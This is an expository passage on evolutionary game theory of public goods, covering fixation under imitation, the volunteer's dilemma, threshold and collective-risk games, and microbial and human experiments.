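If the types earn the same, all N terms in the brackets equal 1 and the probability is 1/N. This value is the usual benchmark for whether selection helps a newcomer.

In Gokhale and Traulsen's test for weak selection in a large population, a lone contributor has a better than 1/N chance of taking over if the sum of (n − j)g(j), from j = 0 to n − 1, is positive. The gains with few other contributors count most, because every takeover starts from small numbers and many attempts end there. In the kitchen with increasing returns the sum is +2, so a lone contributor's chance is better than 1/N even though contributors earn less than free-riders until a quarter of the town cleans. With diminishing returns the sum is −2. Contributors earn more than free-riders while they are rare, but start earning less long before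 they can take over. Hauert and McAvoy show that, in their model with increasing returns, contributors pass the test exactly when the tipping point is below one third.

In a finite population, even a stable mix is temporary, though it can last a very long time. Traulsen and colleagues simulated 20 agents in a two-person game with a stable mix at nine contributors. With selection strength β = 0.05, contributors eventually took over in about 15% of runs. Whether they started as a quarter or three quarters of the population made little difference, because the population first moved to the mix and chance later carried it to one end. At β = 0.1, contributors took over in only about 2% of runs, because the mix was slightly closer to the free-riders' end and stronger selection magnified the difference. According to Traulsen and Hauert, the average time until one type takes over grows exponentially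 with both population size and the strength of selection. The replicator equation's prediction of lasting coexistence is therefore a good one for a large population under strong selection.

### When the whole population is one group

If all N agents belong to the same group, D(X) equals the within-group gap, −c, for every X. Contributors can't offset this gap in all-contributor groups, because there are no other groups.

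This holds even when each agent would gain by contributing. Suppose the five housemates are the whole population and r = 6, so each hour of cleaning gives everyone 1.2. With four cleaners, each cleaner earns 3.8 and the free-rider earns 4.8. The free-rider could earn 5 by cleaning, so a housemate who tried both options and kept the better one would clean. But a cleaner who copies the free-rider because free-riders earn more drops from 3.8 to 3.6, and the three remaining cleaners drop to 2.6. If imitation continues, everyone ends up with nothing.

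Contributors can take over such a population by chance, although free-riders have a considerable advantage. In a group of 20 people who all share one kitchen, with c = 1 and β = 0.1, the fixation formula gives a lone contributor a 1.6% probability of taking over. The probability is 5% for a type that earns the same as the others, and 11% for a lone free-rider among contributors. These probabilities would be the same if cleaning were worth ten times as much.

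### Mutation and the long run

Mutation reintroduces types that have disappeared. In models of imitation, it represents mistakes and experiments. An agent switches type at random with a small probability μ instead of copying anyone. In a large population, this shifts the rest points slightly. Hauert and McAvoy add the term μ(1 − 2x) to the replicator equation and multiply the rest by 1 − μ. With μ = 0.01, the stable mix in the kitchen with diminishing returns moves from 0.25 to about 0.265. With increasing returns, a population that starts at 0.10 settles at a contributor share of almost 0.03 instead of losing all its contributors.

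In a small population with very rare mutation, the effect is quite different. Nearly all the time, the population consists of a single type. Now and then a mutant appears, and its type either dies out or takes over before the next mutant arrives. The fraction of time that the population spends contributing depends on how easily each type displaces the other:

contributors' long-run share = ρ_C/(ρ_C + ρ_F),

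where ρ_F is the fixation probability of a single free-rider among contributors. Under the imitation rule above, ρ_F/ρ_C is exp(−βS), where S is the sum of D(X) from X = 1 to N − 1. The long-run share is therefore 1/(1 + exp(−βS)), which has the same form as the rule for a single act of imitation. For the 20 people with one kitchen, S = −19, and contributors' long-run share is 13%.

### Why only the return in a full group counts

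Wang and colleagues worked out S for public goods games in which the return factor can depend in any way on the number of contributors in the group. They found that, with weak selection and rare mutation, contributors' long-run share is above one half if

r(n) > n(N − 1)/(N − n),

where r(n) is the return factor in a group where everyone contributes. For groups of five in a population of 100, the threshold is about 5.21. The returns in mixed groups make no difference.

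A town of four people who live in random pairs shows why. As the number of contributors, X, goes from 1 to 3, the probability that a contributor lives with a free-rider is 3/3, 2/3 and 1/3, and the probability that a free-rider lives with a contributor is 1/3, 2/3 and 3/3. Both sets of probabilities add up to 2. Over the three states, the benefit of a mixed pair therefore has the same weight in the contributors' total as in the free-riders' total, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

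The same holds for larger groups. Summed over X = 1 to N − 1, the probabilities of being in a group with i contributors come to N/n for both types, for every mixed group. The exceptions are groups of only contributors, which no free-rider can belong to, and groups of only free-riders, which produce nothing. The first kind adds r(n)c to contributors' payoffs (N − n)/n times, and contributors pay c in each of the N − 1 states. The sum is therefore

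S = c[r(n)(N − n)/n − (N − 1)],

which is positive if r(n) exceeds the threshold.

The threshold depends heavily on population size when the population is small. For groups of five, it is 25 in a population of six, 9 in a population of ten and 6 in a population of 25, and it approaches 5 as the population grows. In a small population, each group includes a large share of a contributor's competitors, so its contribution goes mostly to them.

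In a large population, S is approximately N times the average of the gains from contributing, g(0), g(1), …, g(n − 1). Each gain is an increase in the benefit minus c. The increases add up to B(n) − B(0) because the intermediate values of the benefit cancel.

Wang and colleagues tested the result by simulating 100 agents in groups of five, with β = 0.01 and μ = 0.001. They tried a linear return factor, a curved one, and one that stayed at 1.1 unless all five members contributed. The average share of contributors depended on r(5) as the formula predicts, and was much the same for all three.

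Contributors can have the larger long-run share and still die out from some starting points. Suppose the return factor is 1.1 in every mixed group and 7 in a full one. In a large population, G(x) is then −0.78 + 5.9x⁴, and the tipping point is at about 60% contributors. Under the replicator equation, a population that starts with half of its members contributing loses all its contributors. But because 7 is above the threshold of 5.21, contributors have the larger long-run share in a population of 100. This is because the sum S depends on the size of payoff differences as well as their sign, and contributors' lead above the tipping point is much larger than their deficit below it.

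The result also doesn't show a difference that matters under strong selection. The linear kitchen with r = 3 and the kitchen where r falls from 7 to 3 have the same return in a full group, and for N = 100 and β = 0.01, contributors' long-run share is about 40% in both. Under the replicator equation, however, contributors die out in the first kitchen and settle at 25% in the second.

### What the result depends on

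The imitation rule doesn't require weak selection, as long as agents compare average payoffs. The expression 1/(1 + exp(−βS)) is exact for any β when mutation is rare enough, and it exceeds one half whenever S is positive. Weak selection extends the result to other rules. *Universality of weak selection* (2010) showed that many ways of turning payoff differences into imitation behave alike when those differences have little influence.

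Rare mutation is the more demanding assumption. For weak selection, Hauert and McAvoy's guideline is a mutation rate below 1/N², or 0.0001 for 100 agents. *Stochastic Evolutionary Dynamics of Trust Games with Asymmetric Parameters* (2020) uses a limit of 1/(N ln N), or about 0.002. Wang and colleagues' rate of 0.001 is below the second limit but not the first, though their simulations still fit the theory. If there is a stable mix of strategies and selection is strong, mutants arrive long before the mix breaks down. For such games, *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (2015) gives a limit on the order of e^(−N)/√N, or about 4 × 10^(−45) for 100 agents, which no real population could meet.

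If mutation is more frequent, the population spends more time in mixed states. The different group compositions then generally have different weights, as Gokhale and Traulsen explain, and the returns in mixed groups no longer cancel. *Evaluating the structure-coefficient theorem of evolutionary game theory* (2020) found in simulations that conclusions based on rare mutation were less robust than those based on weak selection.

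The cancellation also requires random groups and agents that learn by comparing themselves with others. Du, Wu and colleagues (2014), in *Aspiration Dynamics of Multi-player Games in Finite Populations*, studied agents that tend to switch strategies when their payoff falls below a level they aspire to. Under weak selection, contributors are then the more common type if the sum of C(n − 1, j)g(j) is positive, or equivalently if G(0.5) is positive. The increases in the benefit now have unequal weights, and those in the middle of the curve count most.

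The two ways of learning can favour opposite types. In the kitchen example with the S-shaped benefit, which rises to 6 with five cleaners, suppose that cleaning has a cost of 1.3. The gains from cleaning when zero to four others clean are then −0.9, 0.3, 0.7, 0.3 and −0.9. These sum to −0.5, so imitation favours free-riders. But the average gain when each of the others cleans with probability one half, G(0.5), is 0.3, so agents that compare their payoffs with their own aspirations contribute more often than not.

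It isn't clear that imitation is the right model for people. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, remark that there was little to no evidence of people copying more successful opponents in repeated games on networks, although simulations of such games often assume it. In an experiment by Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues, summarised in a German Physical Society (DPG) conference abstract, people playing a simple game on a lattice changed strategy spontaneously more often than many models assume. If people change strategy spontaneously that often in public goods games too, their groups will usually include both contributors and free-riders, and the returns in these mixed groups will affect how many people contribute.

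## When contributing pays most while contributors are rare

Suppose the boiler breaks in a shared house, and one housemate has to stay at home to let the engineer in. A second who also stays at home loses a day and adds nothing. In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann modelled such problems as a game he called the volunteer's dilemma. Each of n agents decides whether to volunteer, at a cost c. If at least one volunteers, all of them receive a benefit b, which is larger than c. If nobody volunteers, they all receive nothing.

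This is the extreme case of diminishing returns, because the first contribution produces the whole benefit. The gain from contributing is b − c for an agent whose group has no other volunteer, and −c for an agent whose group already has one. The gains change sign once, from positive to negative, so there is exactly one stable mix. A contribution makes a difference only if none of the other n − 1 members contributes, which has probability (1 − x)^(n − 1). The average gain is therefore

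G(x) = b(1 − x)^(n − 1) − c,

and it is zero at

x* = 1 − (c/b)^(1/(n − 1)).

A group has no volunteer if all n members free-ride. At the mix, the probability of this is

(1 − x*)^n = (c/b)^(n/(n − 1)).

If a working boiler is worth 4 to each housemate and a day at home costs 1, c/b is 0.25.

| Group size (n) | Share who volunteer | Average number of volunteers | Chance that nobody volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
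| 2 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 1.5 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 1.4 | 0.23 |

A group of 20 is less likely than a pair to produce at least one volunteer. Volunteers and free-riders earn the same at the equilibrium mix only if, for any given member, the chance that nobody else volunteers equals c/b, which is 0.25 here for a group of any size. The group fails if that member free-rides too, which happens with probability 0.25 in a pair and 0.93 in a group of 20.

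Larger groups also miss the chance to earn more by taking turns. A volunteer earns b − c for certain, so at the mix everybody earns 3 on average, whatever the group size. Twenty housemates who took turns would earn 3.95 each. *Let George Do It* notes that one action serves a group of any size, but each member of a larger group has more reason to leave it to somebody else. Olson had concluded that a larger group is less likely to obtain even a minimal amount of a collective good. Diekmann's formula gives the same result, although the chance of failure never rises above c/b.

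The formula assumes that agents choose independently, which copies of one AI model may not do. It also assumes that they can't agree on who will volunteer. The game has n other equilibria, in each of which a different agent volunteers and the rest free-ride, but strangers who meet once have no obvious way to settle on one.

The two-player relative of this game is the snowdrift game. In the version that *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* gives, a snowdrift blocks the road and traps two people in a car. Getting home is worth b to each, and clearing the snow costs c. If one shovels, the shoveller earns b − c and the other earns b. If both shovel, they split the work and earn b − c/2 each, and if neither does, both earn nothing. The gain from shovelling is b − c if the other person stays in the car and −c/2 if the other person shovels, so the stable mix is at

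x* = (b − c)/(b − c/2).

With b = 4 and c = 1, 86% of people shovel, compared with 75% who volunteer in the two-person volunteer's dilemma. The share is higher because when both people shovel, each does only half the work.

### Experiments with groups of different sizes

Diekmann's formulas predict that as groups grow, each person will volunteer less often and groups will more often end up with no volunteer. Ginzburg (2025), in *Fact-Finding in Social Networks*, observes that experiments support the first prediction but typically not the second.

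Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) found this split in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*. Individuals volunteered less in larger groups, but larger groups failed less often. Their groups had 2 to 12 members and played for 20 rounds, according to Kopányi-Peuker (2018). Kopányi-Peuker's own paper, *Yes, I'll do it*, reports a test with much larger groups, in which 648 people played the game once. A volunteer secured 10 euros for every member of the group, at a personal cost of 5 or 8 euros. The predictions in this table come from Diekmann's formula.

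| Group size | Volunteered at cost 5 | Predicted | Volunteered at cost 8 | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 29% | 20% | 11% |
| 15 | 20% | 5% | 11% | 2% |
| 39 | 23% | 2% | 23% | 0.6% |
| about 100 | 21% | 0.7% | 18% | 0.2% |

The formula fits the results well for groups of three with a cost of 5 euros, but poorly for large groups. Volunteering fell between groups of 3 and 15, but didn't keep falling in larger groups. All 16 groups of 15 or more had at least one volunteer, whereas the formula gives groups of 15 a 52% chance of having one at the lower cost and 21% at the higher cost. In the low-cost group of 103, about 22 people paid for something that one could have provided. Members of that group still earned around 9 euros each on average, compared with 5 euros at the formula's predicted mix.

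Goeree and his co-authors attribute the low failure rate to randomness in people's choices. In their model, people usually choose the option with the higher expected payoff but sometimes choose the other one. The probability that a person volunteers therefore never falls close to zero, and in a large group even a small probability makes it likely that someone will. If each of 100 people volunteers with a probability of 5%, the chance that nobody does is 0.6%.

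*Procedurally Rational Volunteers* also argues that the predicted rise in failures lacks empirical support, and proposes a different solution, drawn from research on bounded rationality. In its simplest form, an agent tries each option once and keeps the one that earned more. Volunteering always earns b − c, so an agent volunteers only if nobody else did when it tried free-riding. This gives x = (1 − x)^(n − 1), where x is the probability of volunteering, whatever the cost. The chance that nobody volunteers is then 25% in pairs, 20% in groups of five and 10% in groups of 20, so failures become rarer as groups grow.

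People also differ in how much they care about the outcome. Campos-Mercade (2020), in *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect*, ran an experiment in which a "victim" started with 20 points and lost one every second until a bystander paid 4 points to stop the loss. Bystanders earned nothing by helping, so any benefit to them came from how they felt about the victim's loss. With one bystander, 61% chose to help immediately. This fell to 18% with two bystanders and 11% with four, mostly because people waited for someone else to act. The share who would never help rose from 25% to 29% and then 35%. Yet victims received help in 75% of cases with one bystander, 93% with two and 98% with four.

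Campos-Mercade attributes the victims' better outcomes to a fixed minority of about 30% who never help. If everyone else eventually helps, a victim goes without help only when every bystander belongs to that minority. Victims should then receive help in 70%, 91% and 99% of cases, which is close to what happened. *Are Victims Truly Worse Off in the Presence of Bystanders?* reports the same pattern in a game about giving money. Individuals gave less when others could also give, but the recipient ended up with more.

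In one large field experiment, people were about as likely to volunteer in large teams as in small ones. Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025), in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, hired more than 2,000 online workers to rate forum comments and then asked for volunteers to rate 30 more. If at least one member of a team volunteered, every member received a bonus of 0.90 euros. Between 51% and 55% volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members. Workers did respond to money, since 68% of those working only for their own bonus volunteered, compared with 27% of those offered no bonus. The ratings served research on hate speech. When workers in a further experiment learned that the extra work had no purpose beyond the payment, team size did affect volunteering.

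The same workers were more likely to volunteer if they expected a teammate to volunteer, although in the volunteer's dilemma that expectation is a reason to free-ride. The correlation doesn't prove that the expectation caused the choice, because people who volunteer may assume that others are like them. But it is a reason not to infer negative frequency dependence in people from the payoffs alone. Most of these experiments varied group size and left the share of volunteers to the participants, whereas microbiologists can set the share by mixing two strains in a flask.

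### Yeast and the private share

Baker's yeast can't take in sucrose, so it secretes an enzyme, invertase, that splits sucrose into glucose and fructose near the cell wall. The cell that made the enzyme captures only about 1% of these sugars, and the rest drift away to nearby cells. Gore, Youk and van Oudenaarden (2009) mixed normal yeast with a strain that makes no invertase. In most cases the two strains settled at a stable mix, according to *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies*, a commentary on this research.

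The volunteer's dilemma can't fully explain this result, because its stable mix requires many groups, and a well-mixed flask is a single group. If all cells in the flask shared the sugar equally, free-riders would always be ahead by c. The 1% of the sugar that producers keep changes this gap.

Let p be the fraction of its sugar that a producer keeps, and measure sugar in units of one producer's output. If the rest spreads evenly, a free-rider gets (1 − p)x and a producer gets p more. Suppose that growth equals the square root of the sugar a cell receives, so that the first bit of sugar matters most. The within-group gap is then

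√(p + (1 − p)x) − √((1 − p)x) − c.

When producers keep 1% of their sugar (p = 0.01) and c = 0.05, a rare producer outgrows non-producers by 0.05, because its private sugar is almost the only sugar in the flask. When nearly every cell is a producer, that private sugar adds only 0.005 to growth, and producers grow more slowly than non-producers by 0.045. The stable mix contains 0.6% producers. This rises to 24% if producers keep 5% of their sugar, and producers take over completely if they keep 10%. If growth were proportional to sugar, the private share would add the same amount to growth at every x, and there would be no stable mix.

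A later experiment in *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation* (Raj and Saini, 2024) fits this account. Raj and Saini grew six cultures in sucrose, each starting with equal numbers of producers and non-producers. After a day, the ratio of producers to non-producers was about 3:7. In glucose or fructose, where invertase is useless, it stayed near 1:1. They then moved 1% of each culture to fresh sucrose every day for about 200 generations, and the ratio rose to about 7:3.

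Producers in all six cultures had duplicated stretches of DNA containing genes for sugar transporters, which probably let them absorb more of the sugar they released. They grew no faster than their ancestors when alone in sucrose, so a general improvement in growth doesn't explain their success. But producers that evolved without free-riders gained a similar advantage, so the change looks like an adaptation to scarce sugar that also protected producers, rather than a response to free-riders. The experiment shows that the balance between the two types shifted, but it didn't test whether producers do better when rare, because every culture began at 1:1.

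The mix of yeast that make invertase and yeast that don't may exist only in the laboratory. Bozdag and Greig (2014), in *The genetics of a putative social trait in natural populations of yeast*, examined 110 wild strains and found that all of them made invertase. They suggest that differences in invertase production reflect how much sucrose is available locally. Three strains from sucrose-rich nectar carried extra copies of the gene and made more of the enzyme.

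### A toxin that needs enough producers

*Bacillus thuringiensis* is a bacterium that infects insects. After an insect swallows its spores, the bacteria use a crystal toxin to perforate the gut, and even those that made no toxin can enter through the holes. The toxin can account for 35% of a cell's dry mass, but it has no effect below a certain amount, and producing more than is needed adds no benefit.

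Patel, Raymond and colleagues (2019) modelled this system mathematically in *Crystal toxins and the volunteer's dilemma in bacteria*. They call it a volunteer's dilemma, though in their main example it takes about 12 producers to give an even chance of infection. Each insect swallows a random sample of spores, so there are many groups, as in Diekmann's game. With 20 spores per insect, their formula gives a free-rider 9% more offspring than a producer if nearly all the other cells make toxin, and 3% fewer if almost none do. Each type does better when it is rare, so the two can coexist. With five spores per insect, producers do better whatever their share of the population, because losing one contributor usually hurts a small group.

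Patel and colleagues cite measurements in which non-producers made 30% more spores than producers. In their example, non-producers' advantage can't exceed 13%, so the real balance between the types may be quite different from the one in the example.

Their model also differs from Diekmann's in how group size affects the chance of failure. When cells can adjust how much toxin they make, larger groups are more likely to infect the host, even though each cell in a very large group makes less. A cell that makes less toxin has more offspring to lose if the infection fails, so selection favors a lower risk of failure.

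### Differences and ratios

By 2007, at least 12 studies covering seven microbial species had reported that free-riders do relatively better when they are rare. These reports conflicted with the biologist W. D. Hamilton's finding that, in the simplest models, the advantage of cooperation doesn't depend on how common it is. Ross-Gillespie, Gardner and colleagues (2007) tried to explain the conflict in *Frequency Dependence and Cooperation*. Their simplest case works like the linear game, in which extra producers help producers and free-riders equally.

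Part of their answer concerns a common measure of free-riders' relative fitness, which is the ratio of free-riders to producers at the end of an experiment divided by the ratio at the start. Suppose producers grow at rate 1 and free-riders at rate 1 + b for time T, where b is now the difference between the growth rates. The measure is then e^(bT). If cultures with more producers have more food and grow for longer, T is larger and so is the measured fitness of free-riders, even though b stays the same.

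If the public good also speeds up growth, the choice of measure can reverse the apparent pattern. In an invented example, free-riders always grow faster than contributors by 0.1 per hour.

| | Few producers | Many producers |
|---|---|---|
| Producers' growth rate per hour | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Free-riders' growth rate per hour | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Difference in growth rates | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Ratio of growth rates | 1.5 | 1.25 |
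| Hours of growth | 10 | 20 |
| Increase in free-riders per producer | 2.7-fold | 7.4-fold |

Free-riders' advantage doesn't depend on the share of producers when it is measured as the difference in growth rates, which the replicator equation uses. The advantage is largest when producers are scarce if it is measured as the ratio of growth rates, and largest when producers are plentiful if it is measured as the change over the whole experiment. Free-riders are ahead in both cultures by all three measures, so producers would decline in both.

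Ross-Gillespie and colleagues tested their explanation with *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that secretes molecules to scavenge iron. They used three pairs of producer and non-producer strains, shook the cultures to prevent clustering, and varied the starting ratio of free-riders to producers from 1:1,000 to 100:1. In all three pairs, free-riders' relative fitness fell as they became more common. Cultures that were almost entirely free-riders reached only about a tenth of the density of cultures with very few.

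They then compared short and long experiments with one of the pairs. After 24 hours, the fitted measure of free-riders' fitness was about 6.9 when they were one in a thousand and 1.3 when they were nearly the whole population. After six hours, the values were 1.4 and 1.1. One would expect this difference if the pattern comes largely from how long the cultures grow.

A falling curve is therefore weak evidence that contributors can persist. The curve also has to cross 1, where neither type gains on the other. In two of the three main pairs it never clearly did, and Ross-Gillespie and colleagues expected free-riders to take over such populations unless groups competed with one another. In the toxin model, which type has the advantage does depend on the share of contributors. Patel and colleagues attribute this partly to the toxin's S-shaped benefit.

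In longer experiments, adaptation unrelated to cooperation can favour whichever type is more common. Morgan, Quigley and colleagues (2012), in *Selection on non-social traits limits the invasion of social cheats*, grew a related bacterium, *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, in an unfamiliar medium. Over 48 hours, free-riders increased whether they started at 50% or 0.01% of the population. Over about 40 generations, they still increased from high starting shares but declined if they started at 0.1% or less. The bacteria were adapting to the medium, and most of the useful mutations arose in whichever type was more numerous. Producers with these mutations therefore outcompeted rare free-riders, even though free-riding itself was still advantageous.

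## When contributing pays only above a threshold share

Suppose five housemates want to get a piano upstairs, and it takes three people to carry it. If only one or two turn up, the piano stays where it is and they have wasted an afternoon. A third person makes the move possible, and a fourth isn't needed. Contributing is therefore worthwhile only if some others contribute too, whereas in the volunteer's dilemma it is most worthwhile when nobody else does. As a result, contributors can do worse than free-riders while they are rare and better once they are more common.

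In a threshold public goods game, every member of a group of n receives a benefit b if at least m of them contribute, and nothing if fewer do. Contributors pay c in either case. An agent is pivotal, meaning that its choice decides the outcome, only if exactly m − 1 of the others contribute. Its gain from contributing is then b − c, and otherwise it is −c. In random groups, the average gain is b times the probability of being pivotal, minus c:

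G(x) = b · C(n − 1, m − 1) · x^(m − 1) · (1 − x)^(n − m) − c

Suppose at least three of five housemates must help to carry the piano upstairs. Having it there adds 4 to each housemate's payoff, and carrying it subtracts 1 from each carrier's, so n = 5, m = 3, b = 4 and c = 1. One housemate's help decides whether the piano gets upstairs only if exactly two of the four others contribute, which has probability 6x²(1 − x)². The expected gain from contributing is therefore G(x) = 24x²(1 − x)² − 1.

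| Share of contributors (x) | Chance of being pivotal | G(x) | Groups that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.81 | 1% |
| 0.286 | 0.25 | 0 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.714 | 0.25 | 0 | 86% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | −0.81 | 99% |

Contributing breaks even when the chance of being pivotal equals c/b, or 0.25. This happens when the share of contributors is 28.6%, the tipping point, or 71.4%, the stable mix. A town that starts with 25% contributors ends up with none, while one that starts with 30% ends up with 71%. At the stable mix, people earn 2.71 on average. They would earn 3 each if everybody contributed, and 3.4 on average if exactly three people in every house contributed.

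The chance of being pivotal is never higher than 0.375. If b/c is below 1/0.375, or about 2.67, the expected benefit never covers the cost. There is then neither a tipping point nor a stable mix, and contribution dies out from any start. (The gains change sign twice, so the sign-change rule allows two crossings or none.)

This kind of collapse is hard to reverse. Suppose the town is at its stable mix when the cost of helping rises from 1 to 1.6, which lowers b/c to 2.5. Contributors disappear, and they don't return when the cost falls back to 1, because a share of zero is below the tipping point. Zhang and colleagues call this hysteresis and found it in all three families of benefit function they studied.

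With the same b, c and n, the threshold determines where the two crossings lie:

| Contributors needed (m) | Tipping point | Stable share | Lowest b/c at which contributors can persist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.29 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 2.37 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 2.67 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 2.37 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |

A higher threshold makes contribution harder to start but more common once established. If m = 1, the game is the volunteer's dilemma. If m = n, a single free-rider makes the project fail for everyone, including itself, so a population of contributors is stable.

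Contributors can persist here even without competition between groups, which many biologists consider rare in nature. Károlyi and Scheuring show this in *Cooperation in public goods game does not require assortment*, using a model in which each agent interacts with random neighbours and then two agents from different neighbourhoods compare payoffs. The model gives the same formula for G(x), and simulations with 2,000 agents closely matched its tipping points and stable mixes. The agents being compared must come from different neighbourhoods, because free-riders still earn higher payoffs than contributors within each one.

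### The many-player stag hunt

In the two-player stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only together, so each should hunt it if the other will and not otherwise. *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas* (Pacheco, Santos and colleagues, 2009) extended this game to larger groups. Its example is the lionesses of Etosha National Park in Namibia. Two of them drive the prey towards one or two others lying in wait. The hunt is impossible with two lionesses, works with three, and works better with four.

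Their model adds a threshold to the linear game. With fewer than m contributors, nobody receives anything, and with i contributors, where i is at least m, each member receives rci/n. Suppose the kitchen has a return factor of 4, so each hour of cleaning gives every housemate 0.8. Without a threshold, a housemate who cleans always loses 0.2, and contributors die out. Now suppose the kitchen becomes usable only when at least three housemates clean. The gains g(0) to g(4) become −1, −1, 1.4, −0.2 and −0.2. The game now has a tipping point at 41% contributors and a stable mix at 82%.

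The threshold makes one or two hours of cleaning worthless, but it allows contributors to persist because the third cleaner now brings each housemate the benefit of three hours' work rather than one. The return factor must also be high enough. Below about 3.3, free-riders earn more at every share of contributors. Above 5, an extra cleaner always gains once the threshold is met, so the stable mix of contributors and free-riders disappears and everyone ends up contributing if the population starts above the tipping point.

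### Critical mass

In sociology, *A Theory of the Critical Mass* (Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira, 1985) models the same problem with people who decide in turn, each knowing how much others have already given. Early contributions discourage later ones if the good has diminishing returns and encourage them if it has increasing returns.

Oliver and her co-authors give the example of phoning city hall about a pothole. In a middle-class neighbourhood, one call gives a 40% chance of a repair, two calls give 70% and three give 80%, so few people bother to call after that. In a poor neighbourhood with little political influence, 20 calls give a 1% chance, 40 give 10% and 60 give 90%. The first 20 calls add an average of 0.05 percentage points each, while the last 20 add an average of four. Nobody has a reason to call first, although many would have a reason to call if 40 others already had. In groups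 of similar people with modest resources, they expect that people will often contribute nothing towards such goods.

A threshold good combines the two effects. People have more reason to contribute as the group gets closer to being one contributor short of the m it needs, but once m people have contributed, nobody else has a reason to.

The critical mass is the small set of unusually interested or well-resourced people who contribute early. In *Whatever Happened to Critical Mass Theory?* (2001), Oliver and Marwell note that many later writers equated it with a threshold. They accept that reading only for increasing returns, where the early contributors cover the start-up costs and bring in others. With diminishing returns, the critical mass provides the good and everyone else free-rides.

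Real collective action may not have increasing returns. *Mapping the Production and Mobilization Functions of Collective Action* reports a survey experiment in which 880 students rated a hypothetical student protest. On average, they thought each additional protester would add less to its chance of success than the one before, though individuals differed. If this pattern is typical, most movements would have little trouble starting but more trouble growing.

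A split between successful and unsuccessful groups does not prove that the good has a threshold. In *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025), 2,591 people in 134 Honduran villages played a linear public goods game in groups of five. The experimenters doubled all contributions and split the total equally within the group, so each unit returned only 0.4 to the person who gave it, however much the others gave. The groups still diverged onto lasting paths of high and low contribution. Because the payoffs had no threshold, the tipping point must have come from how people responded to one another.

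### The collective-risk dilemma

Some groups contribute to avoid a loss rather than to obtain a gain. In the collective-risk dilemma, members risk losing all their savings if their group misses a target. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) introduced it in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which later repeated part of the experiment, describes the design. Each group had six people, who received €40 each and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, they kept whatever they hadn't given, and the experimenters spent the fund on a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell short, they lost their remaining money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%. Ten groups played at each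 level of risk.

| Risk of loss | Each keeps if all give half | Each expects if nobody gives | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

The failures at 10% risk were reasonable, since people expected to keep more by giving nothing. At 50%, giving and not giving were worth the same. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), a study of AI models playing this game, has the same break-even point. Failure clearly cost the players money only at 90%, and the groups that failed there narrowly missed the target.

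The replicator equation leaves out a coordination problem that people in a fixed group face. *Avatar Exposure and Strategic Coordination in Virtual Reality* (2026) describes two kinds of equilibrium in a two-player threshold game about sorting recycling. In the first, both players free-ride and earn €14.20 each, and neither gains by contributing because neither can reach the target alone. In the second, their combined contributions just reach the target, so neither wants to do less or more. An equal split then earns them €20 each, but many other splits also reach the target exactly. Players who all want to succeed can therefore fail because each expects someone else to do a little more.

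It also matters whether people know where the threshold is. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* found that a known threshold made success virtually certain, even when players were unsure how much damage crossing it would cause. When they were unsure where it lay, cooperation collapsed. The piano example shows why. If the housemates think the job could take anywhere from one to five people, with equal probability, each helper raises the chance of success by one fifth. That is worth 0.8 to each housemate, but the helper gives up 1. The game therefore becomes linear, with an expected loss of 0.2 from helping at every share. Knowing the threshold doesn't guarantee success, since the groups that failed at 90% risk also knew theirs.

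Santos and Pacheco (2011), in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape*, from the tragedy of the commons, put the dilemma into an evolutionary model. A contributor gives up a fraction c of its savings. If fewer than m members contribute, the whole group loses its savings with probability p. If savings are worth 1, p takes the place of the benefit b, and the average gain from contributing is p times the probability of being pivotal, minus c. For groups of six with a threshold of three and c = 0.1, a large population has these crossings:

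| Risk of loss (p) | Tipping point | Stable mix |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12% | 74% |
| 75% | 15% | 70% |
| 50% | 20% | 63% |
| 25% | none | none |

Higher risk lowers the tipping point and raises the share of contributors in the stable mix. If the risk is below about 29%, contribution dies out whatever the starting share. High risk therefore helps in the model, as it did in the experiment, but the model doesn't predict the experiment's success rates, which came from fixed groups playing for ten rounds.

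In both the model and the experiment, the danger stays constant until the group reaches its target and then vanishes. In *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?*, Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2016) analysed risks that decline in other ways as contributions increase, and found that the shape of the decline strongly affects whether people can sustain contribution. In *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games* (2026), the risk and the cost of contributing also change with the share of contributors. Contribution can then persist at low risk and very low cost, but universal free-riding is always a possible outcome. Whether a population avoids it depends partly on the initial share of contributors.

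### Getting past the tipping point

A small population can cross a tipping point by chance. Santos and Pacheco modelled 50 agents in groups of six, with the same threshold and cost as above, a selection strength of 5 and a mutation rate of 0.01. At high risk, contributors were in the majority most of the time, whatever their initial number. Their formulas put the tipping point at 100% risk between seven and eight contributors. Below it, the number of contributors is more likely to fall than rise at every step, but multiplying the odds of a fall over all seven steps gives only about 11 to 1. Mutation also keeps supplying new contributors. In a population of 500, the same calculation gives hundreds of millions to 1, so a large population is unlikely to cross by chance.

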